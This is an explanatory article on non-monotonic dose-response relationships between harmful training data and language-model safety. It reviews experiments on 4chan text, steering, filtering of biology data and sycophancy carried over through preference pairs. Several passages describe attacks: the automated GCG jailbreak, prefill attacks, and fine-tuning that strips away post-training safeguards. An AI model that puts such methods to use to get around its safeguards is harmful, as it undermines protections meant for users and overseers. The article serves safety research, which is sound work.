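# Non-monotonic dose-response relationships between harmful training data and model safety

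## Dose-response curves and harmful training data

A dose-response relationship describes how an effect changes with the amount of its cause. Toxicologists usually plot the size of a chemical's effect against its dose and use the curve to judge how much of the chemical people can safely take in. Researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to draw the same kind of curve for training data. The dose is the share of the training data that is harmful, and the effect is how safely the trained model behaves.

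Harmful training data means examples that show or teach behaviour the developer does not want, such as abusive forum posts, bad medical advice or computer code with security holes. Some experiments suggest that a model can be safest, or least safe, at an intermediate share of harmful data, although one would expect safety to fall steadily as that share grows. Toxicologists call a dose-response curve that changes direction in this way non-monotonic. They have long argued about how to recognise such curves, and much of what they have learned also applies to language models.

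### How harmful data enters training

The first large stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

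Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, follows a common sequence of three steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions.
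- Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets it problems, mostly in mathematics, and rewards the answers that a rule-based program finds correct.

Harmful text gets into pretraining data because the web contains a lot of it. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, developers commonly filter out toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs, before training. Filters miss some of it, though, and text can also be harmful without being offensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) deals with what people write about AI and the possibility that a model picks up bad behaviour from accounts of AI behaving badly.

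Post-training sets are far smaller, though still too large for anyone to check by hand. The one in *Alignment Pretraining* has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 300,000 of the fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between a chatbot and real users, whose requests vary widely. Other examples come from other models. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student can copy the teacher's faults along with its skills. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of that name, explains how its developers filter such material. Each phase of filtering removes at most 1% of most datasets. The filters drop truncated answers, text with unsuitable licences and mentions of cut-off dates, so well-formed bad advice would pass through them.

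Preference pairs can also introduce harmful behavior, though less obviously. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that in 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, a large model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. The method assumes that the large model's response is better. If the large model is also more sycophantic than the small one, training reinforces sycophancy along with quality, even if every prompt is about something harmless.

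Different companies sometimes handle different stages of training, so harmful data can enter after the original developer has filtered its own data. For example, a customer might fine-tune a finished model on insecure code. Researchers also add harmful data deliberately to measure its effect.

### Dose, response, endpoint, arm and seed

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *IRIS Glossary* defines a dose as the amount of a substance available to act on the body after crossing its outer boundary. The agency distinguishes this from the potential dose, which is the amount a person swallows, inhales or applies to the skin. Experiments on training data usually measure dose as the harmful proportion, the percentage of the training data that is harmful. This is closest to a potential dose because it describes the data the developer supplied, not how much of it the model learned.

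The response is the measured safety outcome of the trained model. Measuring it requires an endpoint, which is a particular test and a way of scoring it. For example, an endpoint might be the percentage of replies to 1,000 fixed prompts that a named classifier labels toxic. Each dose-response curve is specific to its endpoint. As the harmful proportion of the training data rises, the same models could give more toxic replies and also get better at recognising toxic text, so one curve would show worsening and the other improvement.

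Each training condition in an experiment is called an arm. Li and colleagues, for example, trained arms with 0% to 25% toxic text, in steps of five percentage points. The 0% arm is the baseline for comparison, like the control group in a toxicology study. Training also involves chance, since a model starts from random settings. A number called the seed determines these settings. Repeating an arm with new seeds shows how much its results vary when nothing else changes. Li and colleagues used two seeds for each arm.

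### The shapes a curve can take

A dose-response curve is monotonic if it never reverses direction as the dose rises, though it may stay level in places. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal, 2009) points out that such a curve can also bend, provided its slope keeps the same sign. *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues, 2012), a review of chemicals that interfere with hormones, gives the usual definition of a non-monotonic curve as one whose slope "changes sign somewhere within the range of doses examined". The dose at which the sign changes is the turning point.

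Whether a dose-response curve is monotonic can depend on the range of doses tested. If toxicity falls until harmful data makes up 15% of the training set and rises after that, a researcher who tests doses up to 25% gets a non-monotonic curve, while one who stops at 10% gets a monotonic one. Detecting a turn requires at least three doses, because the response at a middle dose must be either higher or lower than the responses at the doses on both sides of it.

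The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of toxic replies at six harmful proportions for five common shapes.

| Shape | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Saturating | 10 | 22 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| U | 24 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| Inverted U | 10 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 16 | 11 |

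A threshold is a dose below which there is no effect, or none that the test can detect. The EPA explains that many poisons should have one because, when many cells do the same job, a chemical has to destroy a substantial share of them before any harm appears. The agency assumes no threshold for substances that cause cancer, since a few molecular events in a single cell could start a tumour.

A saturating curve levels off at high doses. Hormones act by attaching to receptors in cells. Myers and colleagues explain that once a chemical occupies virtually all of these receptors, a larger dose cannot change the response through them. Threshold and saturating curves are both monotonic, however sharply they bend.

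U-shaped and inverted-U curves both change direction, but what they show about safety depends on what the endpoint counts. If it counts toxic replies, the dose at the bottom of a U is the safest and the dose at the top of an inverted U is the least safe. Counting harmless replies instead would turn each shape into the other, even though the models are the same.

A dose-response curve can also change direction more than once. In *The Fungicide Chlorothalonil Is Nonlinearly Associated with Corticosterone Levels, Immunity, and Mortality*, three of four amphibian species died more often at low and high levels of the fungicide than at intermediate levels or with none, so deaths rose, fell and rose again as the dose increased.

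### Hormesis and the case of nutrients

The best-known name for a dose-response curve that changes direction is hormesis, though the term covers only one such pattern. *The frequency of U-shaped dose responses in the toxicological literature* (Calabrese and Baldwin, 2001) defines it as stimulation at low doses and inhibition at high doses. The term dates to 1943, when Southam and Ehrlich found that a red cedar extract that inhibits wood-rotting fungi made them grow at low enough doses (*Hormesis and Female Sex Hormones*). The stimulation is usually modest. *Hormesis*, a 2026 paper on aloe vera extracts, puts its peak at 30–60% above untreated controls.

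The term "hormesis" now covers low-dose effects that are either stimulating or beneficial, but a stimulating effect can be harmful. Mushak (2007), in *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships*, gives the example of cancer drugs that suppress tumours at normal doses but may make tumour cells multiply at low ones. He also objects that the definition of hormesis has shifted over the years to fit whatever data its supporters had collected.

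Vitamins and minerals produce a U-shaped curve for another reason. Too little of the nutrient causes deficiency and too much is toxic, with an acceptable range in between. *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, treats these as two distinct biological processes that overlap, and distinguishes this pattern from hormesis. In hormesis, according to the review, the low-dose effect may come from the organism adapting to a mild stress or overcompensating for it. An organism needs vitamins to stay healthy, but it does not need the poison.

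A U-shaped curve for training data could reflect either a nutrient-like effect or hormesis. Perhaps a model trained on no toxic text lacks something it needs, such as a clear internal representation of toxicity, while a model trained on too much learns to produce it. That would resemble the nutrient case. Hormesis would require the model to react against a small dose of harmful data and end up better for it. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two, so calling every U-shaped curve hormesis assumes an unproven explanation.

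### How two one-way processes make a U

Neither explanation requires any one process to reverse direction. More and colleagues credit Conolly and Lutz with observing that monotonic responses in different parts of a biological system can combine into a non-monotonic overall response. The same can happen when a model is trained in two stages.

The following example and its numbers are invented. If p is the percentage of pretraining data that is harmful, the base model gives toxic replies at a rate of 30 + 2p percent, so more harmful data always makes it worse. In this example, post-training removes toxicity more effectively from models that have seen more of it, and the share it fails to remove is 0.2 + 0.8·exp(−p/5). The exponential term shrinks by about 18% with each added percentage point, so this share falls from 1 towards a floor of 0.2. The finished model's rate of toxic replies is the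 base model's rate multiplied by this share.

| Harmful proportion p (%) | Raw toxicity (%) | Share left after post-training | Final toxicity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.000 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.494 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.308 | 15.4 |
| 15 | 60 | 0.240 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 70 | 0.215 | 15.0 |
| 25 | 80 | 0.205 | 16.4 |

As the percentage of harmful data increases, raw toxicity rises and the share left falls. Their product, the finished model's toxicity, falls while the share left is shrinking proportionally faster than raw toxicity is growing, and rises once it is shrinking proportionally more slowly. The first percentage point of harmful data raises raw toxicity from 30 to 32, or by about 7%, but cuts the share left by more than 14%, so the finished model becomes less toxic. Between 24% and 25%, raw toxicity grows by 2.6% while the share left shrinks by only 0.6%, so the finished model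 becomes more toxic. Setting the slope of the product to zero gives (8 + 0.8p)·exp(−p/5) = 1, which puts the turning point just below 15%.

The U in this example depends entirely on the second assumption. If post-training left one fifth of the toxicity in place at every dose, final toxicity would be 6 + 0.4p, a straight line that rises from its lowest value at zero. Explaining a real U this way therefore requires evidence that post-training works better on models trained on more harmful data. A rise in the base model's toxicity does not support the explanation, because it would be expected either way.

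### Why the direction of the curve matters

If toxicity never falls as the harmful proportion rises, removing harmful data either lowers toxicity or leaves it unchanged. A developer should then filter as thoroughly as cost and side effects allow. If toxicity first falls and then rises, removing all the harmful data may not be best. In the invented example, cutting the harmful proportion from 25% to 15% lowers final toxicity from 16.4% to 14.4%, but cutting the proportion further to zero more than doubles toxicity.

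Toxicology has long faced a version of this problem. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, trace the usual approach to the maxim "the dose makes the poison", a paraphrase of the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus. Regulators test high doses and use the results to predict the effects of lower ones, which works only if the curve is monotonic. Myers and colleagues show how this can fail with bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. Prostate cancer cells multiplied faster than untreated cells when exposed to 1 or 10 nanomoles per litre, but not when exposed to 100. A standard test that worked down from high doses would have recorded no effect at 100 and stopped without testing the lower doses.

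An experiment that compares only a fully filtered model with an unfiltered one has the same weakness. With the invented numbers, models trained on data with 0% and 25% toxic text would give toxic replies 30% and 16.4% of the time. A researcher would miss the minimum between them and could easily conclude that more toxic text is always better.

Toxicologists still dispute how common non-monotonic dose-response curves are, and a change in direction matters only if it occurs at doses relevant to a decision. According to *EthoCRED*, a 2024 framework for judging studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, a reversal at high concentrations does not prevent researchers from estimating risk if the curve is regular at low concentrations. Most practical choices about training data also involve low proportions of harmful data. Li and colleagues call even their own 25% arm exaggerated and advise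 against training at that level.

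## The experiment that found a best proportion of toxic text

The main evidence for a best proportion of harmful text in pretraining data comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which Li and colleagues released in May 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They argue that developers should judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after post-training. In their experiment, toxic text made base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove. After detoxification, the models were least toxic when about 10% of the pretraining text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

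The Decoder's headline, *Scientists discover that feeding AI models 10% 4chan trash actually makes them better behaved*, leaves out the treatment. Without that treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the one trained on clean text.

Earlier research had shown that alignment training tends to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, so later changes can easily reactivate it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if a model's knowledge of toxicity survives post-training anyway, it might help to make that knowledge clearer from the start.

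### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. C4, which is web text already filtered for quality and toxicity, served as the clean text, and the 4chan posts served as the toxic text. The dose is the share of text that came from 4chan. This only approximates the share of toxic text, because some C4 pages are offensive and some 4chan posts are harmless.

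Every arm had the same amount of C4, and the researchers added 4chan text on top. High-dose models therefore could not have done worse because they saw less clean text, but they did train on more text overall. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Those totals imply that the top arm had 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, or about 22% of the mixture rather than the stated 25%, so the doses are best treated as approximate. Six arms with two seeds each produced twelve models, and each model took up to 12 hours to train on 16 high-end processors.

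### Superposition and entanglement

The proposed mechanism concerns how a model stores concepts. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Models seem to represent many features of a text, such as its language or toxicity, as directions in this space.

A model needs to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles to one another. This overlap, called superposition, makes it hard to edit a single feature, because pushing activations along one direction also moves them along every direction that overlaps with it. If toxicity overlaps with ordinary concepts, suppressing it will also damage those concepts.

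Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, then the entanglement of feature i is the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so entanglement is 0 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

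For example, three features in a plane are spread as evenly as possible when their lines are 60° apart, which gives each an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of the lines move to 20° apart, the third can be 80° from both. Its entanglement then falls to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94. So one feature can become easier to edit while others become harder.

When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), however they are arranged. This limit is called the Welch bound. For three features in two dimensions it is 0.5, which is the value for the even spread.

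### The toy transformer

To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on artificial sequences. The sequences came from three generators called cyclic Markov chains, each of which runs through the same four symbols by its own rules. Each chain contributes four distinct sequences, which makes 12 features. The network had only four dimensions to represent them, so the Welch bound, which Li and colleagues treat as the lowest possible average entanglement, is √(8/44), or 0.43.

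They then made one chain rarer than the other two and varied its share of the data, training ten networks with different seeds on each dataset. The common chains' features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. The rare chain's features were more entangled than that when its data was scarce, but their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the common chains' level as its share grew.

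Toxicity in a filtered corpus such as C4 would correspond to the rare chain in the toy model. A model that has seen little toxic text might represent toxicity along directions that it mostly uses for other things, and more toxic text would separate toxicity from them. This is a reasonable explanation for why some toxic text could help, but not for why a larger amount should hurt. Entanglement in the toy model only falls and then levels off, so on that evidence alone, one would expect the benefit to level off as well.

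### Looking for toxicity inside the language models

Li and colleagues used probes on Olmo-1B instead of calculating its entanglement, which would require a list of the model's features. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from the model's activations, in this case whether people had judged the text toxic. If a probe that draws a single straight boundary classifies texts accurately, the model has represented the concept in a form that is easy to read from its activations.

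The 8,960 texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign statements about 13 demographic groups. For each text, the researchers collected activations from all 384 of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They fitted a probe to each head on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were more accurate on average than probes on the C4-only model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

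The average gain of about one point is small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Steering alters only the most accurate heads, so these matter most for it. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and found about 6 toxic tokens for the C4-only model and 11 for the model trained on 4chan.

These comparisons cover only the 0% and 25% arms, so they cannot show whether the representation of toxicity is best near 10%. Only one related measure covers every arm, and it suggests that it is not. When asked to label ToxiGen texts as toxic or not, the base models did consistently better as the proportion of 4chan text rose. General knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%.

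Knowledge of toxicity apparently kept growing well past the dose at which the treated models began to get worse, so something else must account for the upturn. Two possible causes would produce the same upturn. The base model's own toxicity might grow faster than the improvement in removing it, in which case two one-way processes combine to form a U. Or, as Li and colleagues suggest, too much toxic text might make the model harder to steer.

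### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its trained parameters alone. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention, first developed to make models more truthful. It has three steps:

1. Find the direction in each attention head that best separates toxic from non-toxic text.
2. Choose the heads in which this separation is most accurate, here the top 30.
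3. As the model generates each token, add a fixed push to the activations of those heads, away from toxicity.

The researchers tried three push sizes, 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. A stronger push removes more toxicity but does more damage to everything else the model represents along overlapping directions.

Later work supports the link between a clear representation and successful steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts by how easily a linear method could read them from a model, and found that the scores correlated with the largest effect steering achieved, at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But it compared different concepts within a model, whereas Li and colleagues need the relationship to hold for one concept across models trained on different data. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

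### Toxicity before and after treatment

The researchers measured toxicity with 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences used to test how readily a model produces offensive continuations. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, scored each continuation from 0 to 100. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the sentences, found that further training on other text made models less toxic when writing without a prompt, but they could still produce toxic text when prompted. It raised the question of whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data.

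Without treatment, toxicity rose with the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 20%, as one would expect. Other experiments had similar results. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found a steady rise in unsafe output from image generators, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that dropping the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced the social bias of small language models more than dropping the same number of harmless sentences.

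At all three steering strengths, ToxiGen scores instead fell as the proportion of 4chan text rose to 10%. They then climbed again but stayed below the score of the steered C4-only model. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size, and say practitioners should find their own figure by experiment.

The table below gives the full results for the C4-only and 10% models. The loss in the last column measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so the rise in loss after a treatment shows how much general ability the model has lost. MEDA and INST are earlier methods that label each training text with its toxicity and then prompt the model with a non-toxic label.

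| Pretraining text | Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| C4 with labels | MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| C4 with labels | INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
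| C4 only | Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Li and colleagues stress that weak steering of the 10% model beats the established methods, scoring lower on both tests than prompting, MEDA, INST, supervised fine-tuning or DPO (direct preference optimization) applied to clean data. Those comparisons change both the treatment and the training data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing the same treatment on both models.

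On that comparison, the 10% model still looks much better. Weak steering left the C4-only model with 88% of its original ToxiGen score and the 10% model with 33%. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the figures were 80% and 44%. Between these two doses, weak steering therefore removed a larger share of toxicity from the model trained on more toxic text, as the two-process explanation of a U-shaped curve requires.

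### Comparing the models at similar loss

The same strong steering reduced general ability more in the 10% model than in the C4-only model. It raised loss from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 10% model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the C4-only model. The gap is larger in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity rose by 84% in the 10% model and by 32% in the C4-only model.

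That difference does not fit the proposed mechanism well. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 10% model, steering at a given strength should do less collateral damage to that model. Its damage was instead equal to the other model's under weak steering, about twice as large under medium steering and more than twice as large under strong steering. The results do not refute the mechanism, because each level of steering also removed far more toxicity from the 10% model. They do suggest that a setting of 12 steers one model more strongly than the other.

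A model can always become less toxic by becoming worse at writing, so a fair test compares toxicity at similar loss. *GAPS* (2026) does the equivalent for steering methods, comparing their perplexities at matched levels of toxicity. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison at similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 10% model keeps its advantage, scoring 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4-only model scores 19.82 at 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears, as the 10% model scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4-only model scores 13.33 at 2.88.

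Drawing straight lines between neighbouring steering strengths gives estimates at exactly the same loss:

| Loss | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 10% model leads by almost four points under light steering but has lost its lead by the time loss reaches 2.88. On ToxiGen, it leads by at least 12 points throughout. The probes may partly explain why the results differ between the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues fitted the probes to ToxiGen texts, so if they steered along the same directions, the steering was based on text very similar to the ToxiGen test. Posts from 4chan may also resemble ToxiGen's statements about minorities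 more than they resemble the unfinished sentences in Real Toxicity Prompts.

The 10% model has another small advantage in all these comparisons. Li and colleagues chose it because it had the lowest steered toxicity on ToxiGen, and the best of several noisy results usually looks somewhat better than it would if the experiment were repeated.

Prompting offers a cleaner comparison because the 10% model and the C4-only model had the same loss, 2.62, when told to be respectful and avoid toxic content. With this instruction, the 10% model scored about three points lower than the C4-only model on ToxiGen and six points lower on Real Toxicity Prompts. The instruction barely changed the C4-only model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts, which went from 31.15 to 31.00.

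### Results for fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers rely on steering to make a chatbot safe, so the results for ordinary post-training may matter more. Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to models whose training data contained 0% to 20% 4chan text. For this post-training, they used general-purpose instruction and preference datasets with no special focus on toxicity.

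| 4chan text | ToxiGen, fine-tuning | Real Toxicity Prompts, fine-tuning | Loss, fine-tuning | ToxiGen, DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO | Loss, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

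The DPO results are the best evidence in the paper that some toxic text can help. With 10% 4chan text, the score on Real Toxicity Prompts fell by more than half, from 29.67 to 13.02, while loss rose by only 0.02. With 5%, the model was less toxic on both tests and had a slightly lower loss, so a loss of general ability cannot explain the improvement. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO on the 10% model did slightly better than strong steering of the C4-only model, with a much lower loss.

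After supervised fine-tuning, the dose-response curve had the same shape, but the differences were much smaller. The best arm scored less than two points below the 0% arm on ToxiGen and just over two points below it on Real Toxicity Prompts. Loss also rose slightly with each dose. The size of the benefit evidently depends heavily on how the model is trained or steered after pretraining.

The proportion of toxic text that gave the lowest score also varied slightly between benchmarks. For both treatments, it was 15% on ToxiGen and 10% on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 10% and 15% arms never differ by more than 0.6 points, so the results do not clearly favour either, and it would be more accurate to give the best proportion as a range from 10% to 15% than as 10%. The rise from the lowest point to the 20% arm is also modest, between 0.6 and 3 points, and the paper does not report how much these scores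 varied between seeds. Two seeds would be few for deciding whether such a rise is more than chance.

### The jailbreak test

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining text makes a model harder to attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used GCG, an automated attack that has access to a model's internal workings and searches for text that will make it comply, on 200 harmful requests. The attack succeeded this often:

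| Pretraining text | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering clearly helps both models, but the further advantage of the 10% model is much less certain. The attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests (46%) against the steered C4-only model and on 77 of 200 (38.5%) against the steered 10% model. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200), or 4.9 percentage points, so the observed difference of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in eight.

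Both models may have faced the same 200 requests, in which case a paired analysis would be more appropriate. The difference would then be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two models had different outcomes on 57 or fewer requests. The published percentages do not show how many requests differed in outcome. The 10% model had also lost more general ability under strong steering than at any other setting, so some attacks may have failed because it could no longer write a coherent harmful answer.

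### Replications and replies

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of the dose-response curve. Several later papers build on the general finding, and others test related ideas.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) comes closest to a reply. The researchers removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions while answering others. If a model needs to know a subject to handle it properly, the filtered models should have struggled. The models pretrained without individual medical tokens did better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often with no notable increase in other refusals. But when whole documents were removed instead, the models refused ordinary questions almost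 as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford do not think this contradicts the work on toxicity. To refuse all medical questions, a model only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. Toxicity is harder to recognise in this way because toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words, which even a model trained on clean text has seen many times. They tested this explanation by checking whether probes could tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. In the filtered models, the probes did this poorly, although they could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as in the unfiltered model. Exposure to a subject therefore seems to help a model draw distinctions within it, which fits Li and colleagues' account. The finding also suggests that their result may not extend to dangerous knowledge, where a blanket refusal is often good enough.

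*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different group, cites the toxicity experiment for the idea that unsafe material helps a model tell safe from unsafe. Li, Tang and colleagues compared ways of treating such material in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where the harmful text explained how to cause a bad outcome. One model trained on data without this text, and another trained on a version rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous. Attackers who supplied the first words of an answer succeeded 30.6% of the time against the model trained without the text and 43% against the one trained on the rewritten version. Keeping information about harm did not help here, even with a warning attached. The models had only 135 million parameters, and the comparison did not vary the dose of harmful text.

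Li and colleagues steered base models, so their results may not fully carry over to finished chatbots. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) found that its method for steering models towards honesty scored 83% lower on the final instruction-following version of Olmo 3 than it had after supervised fine-tuning. A version trained for reasoning remained steerable, so post-training does not always make models harder to steer.

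Some other methods also control models better than steering does. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which steering performed poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. Their own method also builds in control during pretraining, but without relying on added toxic text. They give the model a separate input that describes features of the text to come, and train it to rely on that input when predicting the next token. Users can later set those features. Their model of about three billion parameters responded more strongly to this control than comparable open models did to prompts or steering, and it kept responding when an adversary wrote prompts to counteract the control.

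## Other evidence on keeping harmful text in pretraining

Li and colleagues' result for toxic text may not hold for other kinds of harmful data. Even if including some abusive posts helps, that doesn't justify including instructions for making a virus more infectious. Later experiments tried removing harmful text, rewriting it, changing when it appears in training, and raising its share of the data. Few tested enough doses to find a turning point, and most trained only one model at each dose.

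### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for removing as much harmful text as possible comes from a study of biology data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for safeguards for open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so a safeguard has to survive further training by someone who wants to undo it.

The researchers pretrained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, a strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The third had the same filter in the main stage and a weaker one in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents. The weaker filter removed only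 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

These percentages measure how much text the filters removed, not how much of the data was harmful. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so many of the removed documents were probably ordinary biology. Some dangerous documents may also have remained. The three arms can be ranked by dose, but their exact doses are unknown.

The researchers measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore also used a harder subset of 868 questions, which leaves out those that three other models could answer without seeing the question.

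| Model | All questions | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 34.68% |

These results give no reason to think that leaving some of this text in reduces dangerous knowledge. Three doses are just enough to detect a non-monotonic pattern, and there is an apparent one on the harder subset, where the weakly filtered model answered seven fewer of the 868 questions correctly than the strongly filtered one. But the standard error of such a difference is more than two percentage points, or about 20 questions, and on the full test the weakly filtered model scored higher. The results also provide little evidence about small amounts in the main stage, because both filtered models had the same data there.

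The protection lasted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards, added in post-training, within several hundred. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

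However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, and no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. The researchers also tried mixing deliberately wrong biology into the final stage of training, but this often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing.

### Why toxic text might be different

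Filtering had less consistent effects on harmful behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. According to *Deep Ignorance*, both they and Li's group found that, after safety training, filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered models. Both groups suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

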